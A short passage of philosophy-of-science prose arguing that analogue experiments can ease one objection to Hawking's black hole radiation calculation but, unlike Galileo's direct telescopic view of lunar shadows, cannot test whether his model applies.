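The comparison counts against the claim that an analogy can never provide evidence about something out of reach. But Galileo saw the shadows on the Moon itself, through a telescope. No one has made a comparable observation of a black hole's radiation, so the experiments can make one objection to Hawking's calculation less worrying but can't test whether his model applies.
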